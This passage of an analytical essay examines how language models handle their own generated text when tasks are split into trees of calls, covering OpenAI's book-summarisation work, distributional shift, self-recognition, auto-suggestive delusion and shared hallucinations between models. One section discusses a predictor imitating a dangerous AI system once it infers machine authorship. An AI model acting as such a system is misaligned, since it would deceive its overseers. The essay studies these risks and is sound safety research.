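A predictor also has to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. It may be sure that half of engineers would write "repair" and half "monitor", or it may have no idea what engineers would write. Its output could be a fifty-fifty split in both cases, but only the second is a sign of unfamiliar input. Telling the two apart would help with Dai's fourth condition. Dai suggested that failing to predict the next inputs might not be fatal if the model could detect unfamiliar ones and ask for more training data. A predictor could do this by sending a call to a person whenever several explanations fit its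 training examples equally well but imply different replies.

The proposal depends on the model being *calibrated*, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence. Developers can check this on inputs that people have answered, but it may not hold on input the model produced itself, where the warning matters most, so they would have to check again on real half-pages from the current model. Calibration in the parent calls also can't make up for a leaf call that is confidently wrong, as the one for page 412 might be.

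## Summarizing whole books from the model's own summaries

When Dai and Christiano had their exchange, nobody had trained such a system on ordinary prose. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, built one on much the same plan as the bridge program and trained it to summarise novels. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the aim was to find ways for people to supervise tasks that take too long to check directly.

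The models came from the GPT-3 family and could take in only 2,048 tokens, a few pages of a novel. Many current models can take in a whole novel, so developers no longer need a tree of calls just because a book is long. The experiment is still useful because people wrote or judged summaries of the model's own summaries at several levels of the tree.

### The tree of calls

The tree worked like the one for the bridge file but was larger. For a typical book, it looked like this:

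| Height | Calls per book | Text to summarise | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | About 20 | 10 to 13 summaries | 192 tokens |
| 2 | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | The remaining summaries | 384 tokens |

A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense alone, so each call also received the summaries the model had already written at the same level of the tree. If they did not all fit, the oldest were dropped first. Wu and colleagues call these summaries the *previous context*. Early tests showed that including them helped. Supplying the earlier text of the book instead worked less well, because so little of it fitted.

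As a result, even the input to the leaf calls included text the model had written. A leaf call had room for about 1,900 tokens, and the passage took up about 600. Late in a book, the model's own summaries could fill the remaining 1,300, about two-thirds of the input. In the bridge program, the input to the leaf calls contained only what inspectors wrote.

One model handled every height, because the team found that it worked better than separate models for heights 0 and 1. In *Summ^N* (2021), a system for summarising long dialogues and documents, a separate model for each stage worked better. Starting the second stage from the first stage's trained parameters lowered the score on one data set by about two points on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The results may differ because the first stage of Summ^N read dialogue and the later stages read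 prose, whereas a novel and its summary are both narrative prose.

### Imitation first, then comparisons

The team first trained the model by behavioural cloning on summaries that labellers had written. Labellers then compared pairs of the model's summaries of the same input, and the team trained a reward model to predict which summary the labellers would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started from.

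Every call above height 0 needs summaries as input, and having people write them would have been too expensive, so the team generated them by running the best existing model from the bottom of the tree up to the chosen call. A labeller then either wrote a summary of these summaries or compared two that the model had written. As in DAgger, people responded to situations that a model had produced, so the target was no longer in doubt.

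Labellers worked fairly quickly. For a leaf passage, they took about two and a half minutes to read the text, four minutes to write a summary and a minute and a half to compare two summaries.

Only behavioural cloning produces a human-imitating predictor. After reinforcement learning, the model writes what labellers prefer, which may differ from what they would write. The best results came from reinforcement learning. On passages from the beginnings of books, a model with 6 billion parameters did much better after training on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons than after training on 20,000 written summaries. On whole books, the 175-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning were significantly better than the cloned model of the same size.

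In one summary of Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, the cloned model describes the same quarrel on the way to a funeral twice in almost the same words. Labellers rated the summary 1.5 out of 7. Unfamiliar input might have caused the repetition, but language models also tend to repeat themselves on ordinary text when they always choose the most likely next word, as this one did. Wu and colleagues do not report whether the cloned model fell further behind at greater heights, which would have been better evidence of the effect of unfamiliar input.

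### Auto-induced distributional shift

Each version of the model trained on summaries written by a different model, usually an earlier version. In use, it read its own summaries, which differed slightly from those in its training data. Wu and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*. The term comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020). *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* defines it as a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender causes such a shift if it drives away moderate readers and then has to predict the clicks of those who remain. When a program that learned to predict crashes from summer data meets snowy roads, the shift is an ordinary one because the program did not cause it.

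Krueger and colleagues worried mainly about incentives. For example, a recommender might score better by making its users easier to predict. In the book system, a leaf call could make its parent call's task easier by writing summaries that are easy to merge but leave out awkward details. Training did not reward this, because each call was a separate task and no reward passed between calls. The shift in the book system was therefore mostly a side effect of retraining. Reward training of present-day agents, by contrast, often scores the finished task.

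Wu and colleagues say that the effect is worse later in a book and especially higher in the tree. The first leaf call reads only the book's text, so retraining doesn't change its input. A leaf call in the middle of the book also reads the model's earlier summaries. A call at height 1 reads only summaries, and the final call depends on all of the roughly 220 earlier calls, each of which may give a different output after retraining.

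At one point, for example, reinforcement learning had strongly biased the model toward summaries that began "[X] reflects", where X was a character's name. A call at height 1 might then have received a dozen summaries with that opening, even if no labeller had ever responded to such an input. To keep such patterns from accumulating, the team started each round of reinforcement learning from the latest cloned model rather than from the best model so far.

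The team also trained the lower parts of the tree first, since there is little point in teaching a model to merge summaries that are poor or about to change. Training had three phases:

- **First leaves:** the 10 to 13 passages at the beginning of each book.
- **First subtree:** those passages and the one call at height 1 that merges their summaries.
- **Full tree:** calls from anywhere in the book and at any height.

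The team moved to the next phase when the summaries looked good enough, without a fixed rule.

During reinforcement learning on the first subtree, the model summarised the opening passages and then merged the summaries it had just written, so the inputs to the merging call were on-policy. On the full tree, the model wrote only the summaries directly below the merging call, and everything further down came from trees prepared in advance, some by older models. Full-tree training, which reached the greatest heights, therefore also used more outdated inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest generating the trees during training, but the reward model would then have to judge inputs less like its training data.

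Wu and colleagues did not systematically measure how much harm the shift did, so its size is unknown. They report that further training at height 0 generally improved the ratings of summaries at height 1. The extra training changed the input to the calls at height 1, so the ratings should have fallen if unfamiliar input had been the main influence. Either better input outweighed that harm, or practice on leaf passages made the model better at summarising in general.

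### Forty books from 2020

Wu and colleagues tested the system on books that the models could not have seen, the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed almost 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the labellers'. The model confused characters and often listed events without conveying what the book was about. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

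The most surprising result concerns the model trained only on the first subtree. In each training book, it had practised on about 12 of the 200 leaf passages and one of the 20 calls at height 1, and it had no practice at greater heights. Yet labellers rated its summaries of whole books about as highly as those of the model trained on the full tree. The two models also scored similarly on existing tests:

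| Test | First subtree | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| BookSum, ROUGE-1 | 43.19 | 41.51 |
| BookSum, BERTScore | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 21.55 | 21.03 |

BookSum is a collection of books with reference summaries. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. NarrativeQA is a set of questions about books and films. A separate model answered these questions from the summaries, and ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of its answers matches that of the correct ones.

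None of these differences is large. The first-subtree model also wrote longer summaries for BookSum, averaging 806 tokens against the other model's 719. The reference summaries averaged 1,167. The extra length may explain part of the first-subtree model's lead on ROUGE-1. Both models had a length-adjusted BERTScore of 0.174.

The figures in the table don't measure the final call. The team left it out and joined the summaries from the level below, because the final summaries were much shorter than BookSum's references and led to worse answers on NarrativeQA. Memory of famous books may also have raised the BookSum scores, since the team could not rule out that those books were in GPT-3's training data. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) reports that for a few classics, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, two recent models often wrote better summaries from memory than from the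 full text. The ratings of the 40 books from 2020 avoid both problems, so they are the best evidence for the first-subtree result.

The result shows that skill at merging summaries at height 1 carries over to heights 2 and 3. This is encouraging for the bridge program, where labelled examples for the final call would be the hardest to collect. But the first-subtree model had already been trained with its own summaries as input, so the result does not show that a model trained only on human prose could handle them. A model trained only on the first leaves would have been a closer test, although even those calls received some earlier summaries. Wu and colleagues did not include such a model in their ratings of whole books.

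The two models might also have tied because the full-tree training worked badly.

### Why training on the full tree disappointed

The last full-tree model with 175 billion parameters was noticeably worse than the one before it, despite being trained on more data. Wu and colleagues saw this before the final evaluation and decided then to use the earlier model for their other results. They offer several explanations but do not settle on one.

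One is that the labels were worse higher in the tree. When labellers found the input summaries less coherent, they agreed less often about which of two outputs was better. Suppose one input summary says a couple marry and another says they never meet again. One labeller might prefer an output that keeps the wedding, and another might prefer one that omits it. The reward model then learns from contradictory judgements. More labels per input would help average out the disagreement, but would cost more.

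This phase of reinforcement learning may also have included too few leaf tasks. About nine-tenths of the calls in a typical tree are leaf calls, but they made up only about a third of the training tasks. The best full-tree model did worse than the first-subtree model at lower heights and better at higher ones. Since every later summary depends on the leaf summaries, the loss at lower heights may have outweighed the gain at higher ones.

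The mix of tasks does not easily explain the later decline, however, because the last model received lower ratings at every height. Wu and colleagues note that that model might have been better at merging and only looked worse because its leaf summaries had deteriorated. The ratings can't show whether this is true. A fairer comparison would give both models the same input summaries.

The team had barely tuned the largest models because doing so took too much compute, and they could not rule out a bug or bad luck. The cloned model and the reward model had not become noticeably worse on lower tasks, so the team suspected that reinforcement learning was the problem. The failure is therefore weak evidence that input shift makes training at greater heights ineffective.

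### "Her hand in marriage"

Labellers judged each summary only against its direct input, so they compared a height-1 summary with the dozen summaries below it, not with the book pages those summaries covered. This kept the labelling short, but it also trained the model to pass on errors.

In one passage of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance, but the leaf call did not receive it and summarised the request as one for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues report only this leaf error, but we can infer what would probably happen next from the rule for judging summaries.

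Suppose the parent call receives the mistaken sentence along with eleven accurate summaries that don't contradict it. The model writes two outputs, only one of which mentions the proposal. The labeller's instructions penalise leaving out important information, and a marriage proposal is important in a romance, so the labeller prefers the output with the error. If an output correctly said that the man wanted a dance, the labeller would mark it as inaccurate. A parent call that does exactly what its labellers want will therefore repeat the false proposal. Better handling of unfamiliar input would not help here, just as it would not help with the crack on page 412.

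The labellers might not have caught the error at height 0 either, since a person who sees only the same 600 tokens could easily make the same mistake. But labellers often worked through the opening passages of a book in order, so they sometimes knew more than the model did.

The system had two features that could have prevented the error. The previous context might have mentioned a ball, if the model had included the setting. The labellers' guidelines also asked them to mark uncertainty in square brackets, so a leaf summary could have said that he asks for her hand "[maybe in marriage]". This is a simple way to pass on uncertainty instead of error, but it works only if the writer notices that the phrase is ambiguous, and someone summarizing a romance may not notice.

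Wu and colleagues suggested letting labellers consult the book. That might have helped here, but only if something prompted a labeller to check the proposal. It would also have made the reward for the final call measure how well the model had summarised the book itself.

Their ratings give a rough measure of inherited error. Raters scored whole-book summaries significantly lower than any of the individual tasks in the tree. The rating of a final summary against its direct input already reflects any harm that unfamiliar text did to the final call. If the same summary scores lower against the book, most of the further loss should come from what the input left out or got wrong. Readers who have just finished a novel may be stricter judges, but the gap suggests that inherited error was a large part of the problem.

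Input shift may still have caused some of those inherited errors, as when the middle call on the bridge file turned an odd half-page about a strain gauge into a clear but misleading sentence.

### Telling inaccurate input from unfamiliar input

As a model gets better at writing leaf summaries, the summaries become more accurate and probably also more like the well-written prose that the model already handles well. Either change could explain an improvement in the final summary. Wu and colleagues' labellers did some merging tasks with human-written summaries as input, but the paper reports no comparison between human-written and machine-written inputs.

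In the model's summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a character called Mo dies in a crash and later attends a wedding. In the novel, the girl who dies is the narrator, who watches her family as a ghost, and Mo is her friend. A leaf call may have misidentified the narrator, in which case no one reading only the summaries could have recovered the true story. But if both Mo's death and her attendance at the wedding reached the final call, a careful person given the same text would at least have flagged the contradiction.

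Another small experiment by Wu and colleagues points towards missing information. They ran the tree again with a question attached to every call, so that each call could answer the question or summarise whatever was relevant to it. They judged that the final outputs correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries, which had mostly failed because they left out the relevant details. The higher calls still read the model's own outputs, and the model had not been trained with this prompt, so its inputs were probably no more familiar than before.

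Unfamiliar input is still a problem with newer models. *Attention Flows* (2026) compares model-written summaries of novels with those on Wikipedia. Their wording overlapped only slightly more than that of human-written summaries of two different novels, and nearly all of the models used simpler sentence structures than people did. Model-written summaries would therefore still be unfamiliar to a predictor that had learned to merge human-written ones, though this does not show that it would merge them badly.

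*Improving Multi-Document Summarization through Referenced Flexible Extraction with Credit-Awareness* (2022) measures the effect of such a mismatch on a related task. A model selected sentences from several documents with the help of a draft summary. When the system was in use, another model wrote this draft. Training with human-written summaries instead of drafts gave an average ROUGE score of 33.29, and training with machine-written drafts gave 33.68, so training on the kind of input the model would get in use helped slightly. Even this gain may not come from familiar wording. The human-written summaries were the correct answers, so training with them may have taught the model to rely too heavily on the draft.

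*TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether models can organise research papers as experts do. The researchers replaced machine-written summaries and other notes with versions written by specialists, and ran six models on both. The largest difference was on one measure of agreement with the experts' groupings, which rose from 25.6% to 27.8% with the human-written summaries. All the other differences were below one percentage point. Since the replacement changed both the facts and the wording, neither seems to have mattered much on this task, unless their effects cancelled out. But the models did not read summaries of summaries, as a model must in the higher calls of a book tree.

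Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, ran a more relevant test on recent novels. They prompted Llama 3.1 models to summarise books in a tree, without training them for it. In one version, calls above the bottom level of the tree received sentences taken from the book instead of the model's summaries. The larger model's score for matching the facts in expert summaries fell from 42.2 to 23.5, when it should have risen if machine-written wording had been the main problem. The extracts were as long as the summaries but covered fewer events and included more casual dialogue and scenery. The result shows that human-written input can be much less useful than a model's summary, but it doesn't rule out harm from unfamiliar input, because a string of disconnected sentences is also an unusual document.

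The best version gave the higher calls both the summaries and the extracts, and scored 45.6. In a manual check of one book, 72.7% of this version's claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary tree. This supports Wu and colleagues' idea of consulting the source, although one book is very little evidence. Ou and Lapata also had to give the model longer inputs.

A model can also read its own summaries many times in a row. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared a tree with a method in which the model keeps one running summary and revises it after each new piece of the book. A language model checked each sentence of the final summaries for confusing omissions, contradictions and similar faults. The books averaged 190,000 tokens. When Claude 2 read them in pieces of 2,048 tokens, about 93 per book, 78.6% of the sentences in its running summaries had no such fault.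 With pieces of 88,000 tokens, about three per book, 90.9% had none. The tree scored 91.1% with the small pieces and 90.3% with the large ones.

This is consistent with faults building up each time a model rewrites its own text, since text moving up the tree is rewritten only a few times, even when the pieces are small. Revising a summary is also more complicated than merging several, which Chang and colleagues think is the likely reason running summaries usually did worse. Their score measures only whether a summary makes sense, so a summary that clearly and consistently reported a marriage proposal that isn't in the book would lose no points.

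## What a predictor infers from text its copies wrote

A reader can partly infer from a text's wording who wrote it and what they knew. When an engineer writes that a contractor replaced a bearing, the reader can assume that the engineer saw a record of the work. A parent call that learned from people's writing may make the same assumption about a copy's half-page, although the copy may have guessed. It may also detect that a machine wrote the half-page and reply differently as a result. How likely this is depends partly on how much generated text differs from human text.

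### How generated documents differ from human ones

*Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) compared human documents with versions rewritten by language models. A model received the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, or the first 180 words of a news article, and was asked to write the rest. For Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people answer questions in simple terms, the model received only the question. The new texts therefore covered roughly the same subjects as the originals.

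Most of the tests used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Two newer Llama models and two from the French company Mistral served as checks. One of the measures was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses the length of sentences and words to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

| Text | Average grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| News, human | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| News, Llama 2 | 12.7 | 2.1 |
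| News, Llama 3.3 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia, human | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 | 12.4 | 2.1 |

Ju and colleagues also measured four aspects of grammar, such as how deeply phrases sit inside one another. They repeatedly found that the average shifted, the texts varied less, and the long tail of unusually complex texts shrank. But the forum answers varied about as much as people's in sentence depth, and Llama 2's news articles had almost the same average grade as the originals. When averages shifted, they often exaggerated the genre, so encyclopedia articles became more complex and forum answers simpler.

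The gap in the news figures may be misleading because Ju and colleagues calculated the grades without cleaning the articles. A long list with no full stops can get an unrealistically high grade, and a few such pages could account for much of the human spread of 8.2. The gap for Wikipedia is smaller, at 2.7 against 2.1.

A single generated document may look ordinary. If grades on Wikipedia followed a bell curve, about 28% of human articles would score 12.4 or more, which is Llama 2's average. But ten human articles chosen at random would average that much only about 3% of the time. A parent call that reads ten half-pages together therefore has much better evidence of who wrote them than any one of them would provide.

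These figures measure how much the text differs, not whether the differences do harm. Ten uniform half-pages may be easier to merge than notes by ten engineers with different habits. The loss of variety would matter if the unusual sentences were the ones describing unusual damage. Some of the changes went beyond style. The Llama models added more quotations from famous people to news articles, and a made-up remark by an inspector would be false content in a bridge report. Nearly all the models had also been trained to follow instructions, so a model trained only to imitate people might write more like them.

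### From a machine's text to a machine's reply

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) describes how evidence of machine authorship could change a predictor's output. The paper treats a language model as inferring what situation, including what author, probably produced the text so far, and then predicting what would come next in that situation. If the text seems to come from a machine, the most likely continuation may be what a machine would write, even though the user wanted a person's answer.

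Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a short essay on the future of AI by one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." When they instead asked for the author's name at the start, the model gave the name Sophia. Writing the essay first may have given the model evidence that the author was a machine. But they point out that OpenAI's fine-tuning could also have made the model more likely to call itself an AI, and that articles by machines might be more likely to credit the author at the end.

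High quality can also be evidence that a machine produced the work. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game would have suggested human players in 1990 but computers in 2022. Better leaf answers might therefore make a parent call more likely to treat its input as machine-written.

Small clues can add up quickly. The stock phrase in the earlier example turns up in half of the model's sub-answers and a tenth of an engineer's. Suppose the predictor starts with a 1% probability that a machine wrote all ten half-pages and a 99% probability that engineers did. If five contain the phrase, the probability of a machine author rises to about 63%.

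Even then, the predictor should not necessarily reply as a machine, because the half-pages and the reply can have different authors. In the bridge program's training examples, inspectors wrote the reports and engineers wrote the answers, which is evidence that the writer changes between the two. But no example contained half-pages written by a machine, so the examples fit the rule "an engineer always replies" and the rule "an engineer replies to people, and a machine replies to machines" equally well.

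Each decomposition transcript shows a person responding to a machine's sub-answers, which contradicts the rule that machines reply to machines. Training on these transcripts can therefore correct the predictor's guess about who is replying. Even a modest number might be enough, since the predictor only has to learn that one fact. Learning to merge every kind of odd half-page sub-answer would presumably take many more.

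Hubinger and colleagues are less hopeful about splitting up tasks. They worry that a predictor might imitate a dangerous AI system if it inferred that such a system had produced its input. They think passing the output of one run to another makes this more likely, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is hard to explain as human work. They conclude that this "effectively rules out" most approaches based on splitting up tasks, and are generally pessimistic about amplification with predictive models.

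I think this argument is weak for the bridge file. At an hour each, three engineers could write 100 half-pages in about a week, so the half-pages don't require a superhuman author. The argument is stronger for a much larger tree whose intermediate results no group of people could have produced. Hubinger and colleagues consider limiting such predictors to work that people could do.

If a predictor concludes that it is continuing its own text, any reply it gives is a correct prediction of what it would write, so its training objective no longer favors a careful answer over a careless one. Hubinger and colleagues expect that developers will have to solve this problem anyway, because a model that behaved this way would be useless for almost everything.

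### Whether models recognise their own text

The argument applies to a parent call only if the model detects that its input is machine-written and replies differently as a result. There is some evidence that models can detect at least their own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. They measured the *entropy* of each model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident about the next token. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

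The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. For comparison, the entropy of a fair coin toss is about 0.69 nats. The version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text, and not to be an assistant, showed no such effect.

A model's confidence on its own text depends heavily on its stage of training. G. and Lindsey tested versions of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 from successive stages. After supervised training on example replies, the model was more confident on its own text than on other models' text only when the text appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation. In the user's part, it was less confident on its own text. Later training on preferences and rewards made it more confident on its own text in both places.

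A cloned predictor has had only supervised training, and a program would often put sub-answers in the user's part of the conversation. If OLMo 3 is typical, the predictor would not process those sub-answers as it processes its own replies. This is weak evidence against Hubinger and colleagues' concern for parent calls that receive sub-answers this way. But it comes from one family of models, and G. and Lindsey measured confidence while the model read an answer, not the quality of a reply to it.

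Models do much worse when researchers ask them directly who wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on texts that the same ten had written. When asked whether they had written a given text, the models were right 82% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72% for those of about 500, but always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10–11% of the time, which is about chance.

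Some of these failures had little to do with recognising style. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it thought OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The test also included no human writing, so a model could fail it completely and still be good at distinguishing a half-page written by a machine from one written by an engineer.

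Other tests have had mixed results. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites work by Ackerman and colleagues in which the assistant version of a small Llama 3 model recognised its own text on several tasks, while the version without assistant training did poorly. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models did better than chance at distinguishing their earlier output from text that researchers had inserted or edited. The models sometimes relied on superficial cues such as formatting.

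Recognising text as its own may be harder for a parent call than for a model continuing a conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may recognise their output by checking whether it matches what they had internally prepared to write. A parent call can't make this check, because a separate run wrote the half-pages and left only the text. It has to judge authorship from style, a task *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls "amnesic authorship attribution". Summaries may also offer fewer clues than freer writing. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which compares models' news summaries with human ones, describes summaries as a harder case than ordinary generated text, partly because their length is tightly controlled.

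None of this settles whether a model that detects a machine's text then replies as a machine would. An experimenter could test that by giving a cloned predictor the same ten half-pages twice, labelled once as an engineer's work and once as a language model's. Engineers would need to answer both versions too, because a careful engineer might check a machine's work more closely. If the label changed the model's replies in ways it didn't change the engineers', the model's inference about the author would be causing the harm.

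### Mistaking a guess for a report

A parent call can also go wrong by treating a machine's text as if a person had written it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem as *auto-suggestive delusion*, a term taken from Ortega and colleagues (2021). A predictor learns from people who knew things it cannot see, so it correctly learns that their statements are evidence of those things. When it makes a similar statement itself, it treats its own words as the same kind of evidence, although it had no access to the facts.

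In their main example, a stock trader always knows whether a price is about to rise or fall, so every trade makes a profit. A predictor sees the trades and profits but not the trader's information. If rises and falls are equally common, the predictor imitates the trader by buying and selling equally often, and makes a profit only half the time. Yet it predicts a profit after every trade, because every trade in its training data made one.

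Language models could make the same mistake with facts. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that writes "Maxwell" as a guess at who wrote a research paper. Once the name is in the text, the model treats it as established and builds on it.

This can also happen between calls. Suppose a leaf call on the bridge file receives a page scanned too badly to show whether a contractor replaced bearing B2 or only greased it. The call outputs a guess, "Bearing B2: replaced." People with access to the records were right 95% of the time when they wrote sentences like this, but the model's guesses are right only 60% of the time. A parent call that treats the guess as a person's report is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

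Overconfidence can then lead the parent call to accept an error that the program could have corrected. Suppose the parent call looks up the source whenever its confidence in a claim is below 90%. At 60% it would request the page or a better scan, but at 95% it accepts the claim, and the engineer may not learn that the old bearing is still there.

A sentence is true at a different rate when a copy of the predictor writes it than when an engineer does. The wording could be identical, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of text could be zero. A larger model or more examples of people's writing would not help, because the predictor has already learned how much to trust people.

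### Why training on its own outputs should help

Douglas and colleagues argue that a predictor can correct this by training on its own outputs together with what actually happened. Let $h$ be the text that the predictor can see, $o$ the hidden fact, $a$ the statement and $s$ the result of checking it. When an informed person made the statement, the probability of each result is

$$P(s \mid a,h) = \sum_o P(s \mid a,o,h)\,P(o \mid a,h).$$

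When the predictor makes it without seeing $o$, the correct probability is

$$\sum_o P(s \mid a,o,h)\,P(o \mid h).$$

Only the last factor differs. A person's statement changes the probability of the hidden fact, so $P(o \mid a,h)$ depends on $a$, whereas the predictor's statement adds no information beyond $h$. In the bearing example, the unclear page gives a 60% chance that someone replaced the bearing. Reading "replaced" should raise that to 95% if an informed engineer wrote it, and leave it at 60% if the predictor did. If the developers check many such guesses and train on the results, the predictor will learn the lower figure.

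Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches were the same in every game, and the other five were random. A small model was trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code. It could learn the ten fixed positions but not the five random ones. Even so, it tended to predict that the lock had opened as soon as it had set those five, because the lock had always opened at that point in the experts' games.

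They then trained the model on its own games, marking those where the lock stayed shut as failures. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the predicted and true chances that the lock had opened, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. A model that is certain of something with a one-in-four chance would score 1.39. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Training corrected most of its overconfidence without giving it the missing part of the code, just as a parent call could learn to put less weight on "replaced" without learning what happened to the bearing.

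The correction depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the feedback comes from the world, as in the padlock game, where the lock either opens or stays shut. If developers trained a parent call on its own outputs without checking them, the training data would only contain more confident answers following more guesses. Labels from an engineer who reads only the half-pages may not help either, since they can repeat the error, as with the crack on page 412.

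This limits what decomposition transcripts can teach the predictor. They would teach it the right level of trust if the engineer could look up the source, or knew from earlier checks that the model's claims about unclear pages were often wrong. Iterated amplification allows lookups, but the engineer has to use them often enough for the predictor to learn when a sub-answer needs checking.

The proof also assumes that the hidden fact affects the statement only through what the predictor can see. Careless selection of training data would violate this assumption. For example, if developers kept only the half-pages that turned out to be correct, "replaced" would be true in every example, and the predictor would become more overconfident.

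The data also have to be recent, and the predictor has to distinguish who wrote each statement. If better training raised the accuracy of the leaf calls' guesses from 60% to 80%, a parent call that still assumed 60% would underestimate their accuracy by 20 points. If half of the "replaced" sentences came from informed people and half from guessing copies, a predictor that couldn't tell them apart would learn to treat them all as 77.5% reliable. It would then overestimate the copies' accuracy by 17.5 points and underestimate the people's by the same amount.

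Recognising a copy's writing would therefore be useful to the predictor here, although Hubinger and colleagues have reason to worry about this ability. Labelling each half-page is simpler than leaving the predictor to guess from the style who wrote it. Transcripts of engineers responding to labelled half-pages could then teach the predictor how far to trust a copy and that a person should still write the reply.

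Douglas and colleagues' formal analysis covers simple cases, and they did not test the idea on full-scale language models. In a bridge file, the word "replaced" might be a guess on one page and copied from the record on the next. A parent call would need to learn when to doubt a sentence, which is harder than learning to be less confident about one kind of event.

### When models agree about things that don't exist

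If copies make the same guesses, checking one against another is less useful. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a surprising amount of agreement even between different models. The researchers asked a model to make up a concept, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, write a multiple-choice question about it, and mark one of the four answers as correct. Another model, or a new run of the same one, then chose an answer. Since the concept didn't exist, knowledge of physics could not determine the answer.

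The researchers used 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, and 8,840 questions on 17 academic subjects. The answering models matched the marked answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This rose to 86% when the first model had written a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

Some questions gave clues to the marked answer. For most models, it was the longest of the four options in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. But when the researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves, they chose the marked answer for only 35% of the direct questions and 55% of the questions based on a paragraph. The models must have used something that people did not notice or could not use.

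Models do not seem to need assistant training to show this agreement. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well before that training as after it, so a predictor that only imitates text might show it too. Most of the older models Zhou and colleagues tested, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored close to chance. The researchers suspect newer models agree because they learn from much of the same text. The models are unlikely to be simply recalling that text, since web searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the invented concepts.

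This agreement may make generated text easier to read, since a parent call can often predict what a copy would write and so may need fewer words to follow the copy's meaning. Input shift may therefore do less harm than differences in style suggest. The evidence is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues tested whether one model could guess another's answer, not whether it could summarise the other's writing accurately.

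The evidence that agreement hides errors is somewhat stronger. When the researchers added a fifth option saying that the concept did not exist, models often failed to choose it, especially for questions based on a paragraph. The models were much better at identifying the paragraphs as fictional when asked directly. A parent call merging ten half-pages might likewise miss an invented repair that a separate call would flag if asked only whether the repair was real.

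A copy's mistake may also make the reader more confident. G. and Lindsey found that a model's predictions become more certain when its input contains few surprises. If a leaf call makes up a repair that the parent call would also have made up, the repair will seem unsurprising, and the parent call may repeat it confidently. I infer this from the two papers, neither of which tests it.

So generated input is probably easier to read and harder to check. Suppose ten of the 100 leaf answers contain an invented detail. A checker that catches 80% of them misses two, but a checker that would have made most of the same guesses might catch only 30% and miss seven.

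Using another company's model as the checker may not help much. On questions based on a paragraph, models from different families agreed nearly as well as models from the same family. Ordinary mistakes in a summary may be easier to catch than the made-up concepts in Zhou and colleagues' study, because the researchers told the models to make those concepts sound real.

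## Experiments in which a model reads its own outputs and errors

A mistake in a half-page can harm a parent call even if the call never repeats it, because reading mistakes may make the model more likely to make others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of this kind and names it *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more mistakes when its input contains its own earlier ones. Unlike inherited error, self-conditioning makes the model get other things wrong as well.

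### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out intermediate steps. The list and all the earlier totals stayed in the input.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have more than a 50% chance of completing 68 turns without a mistake.

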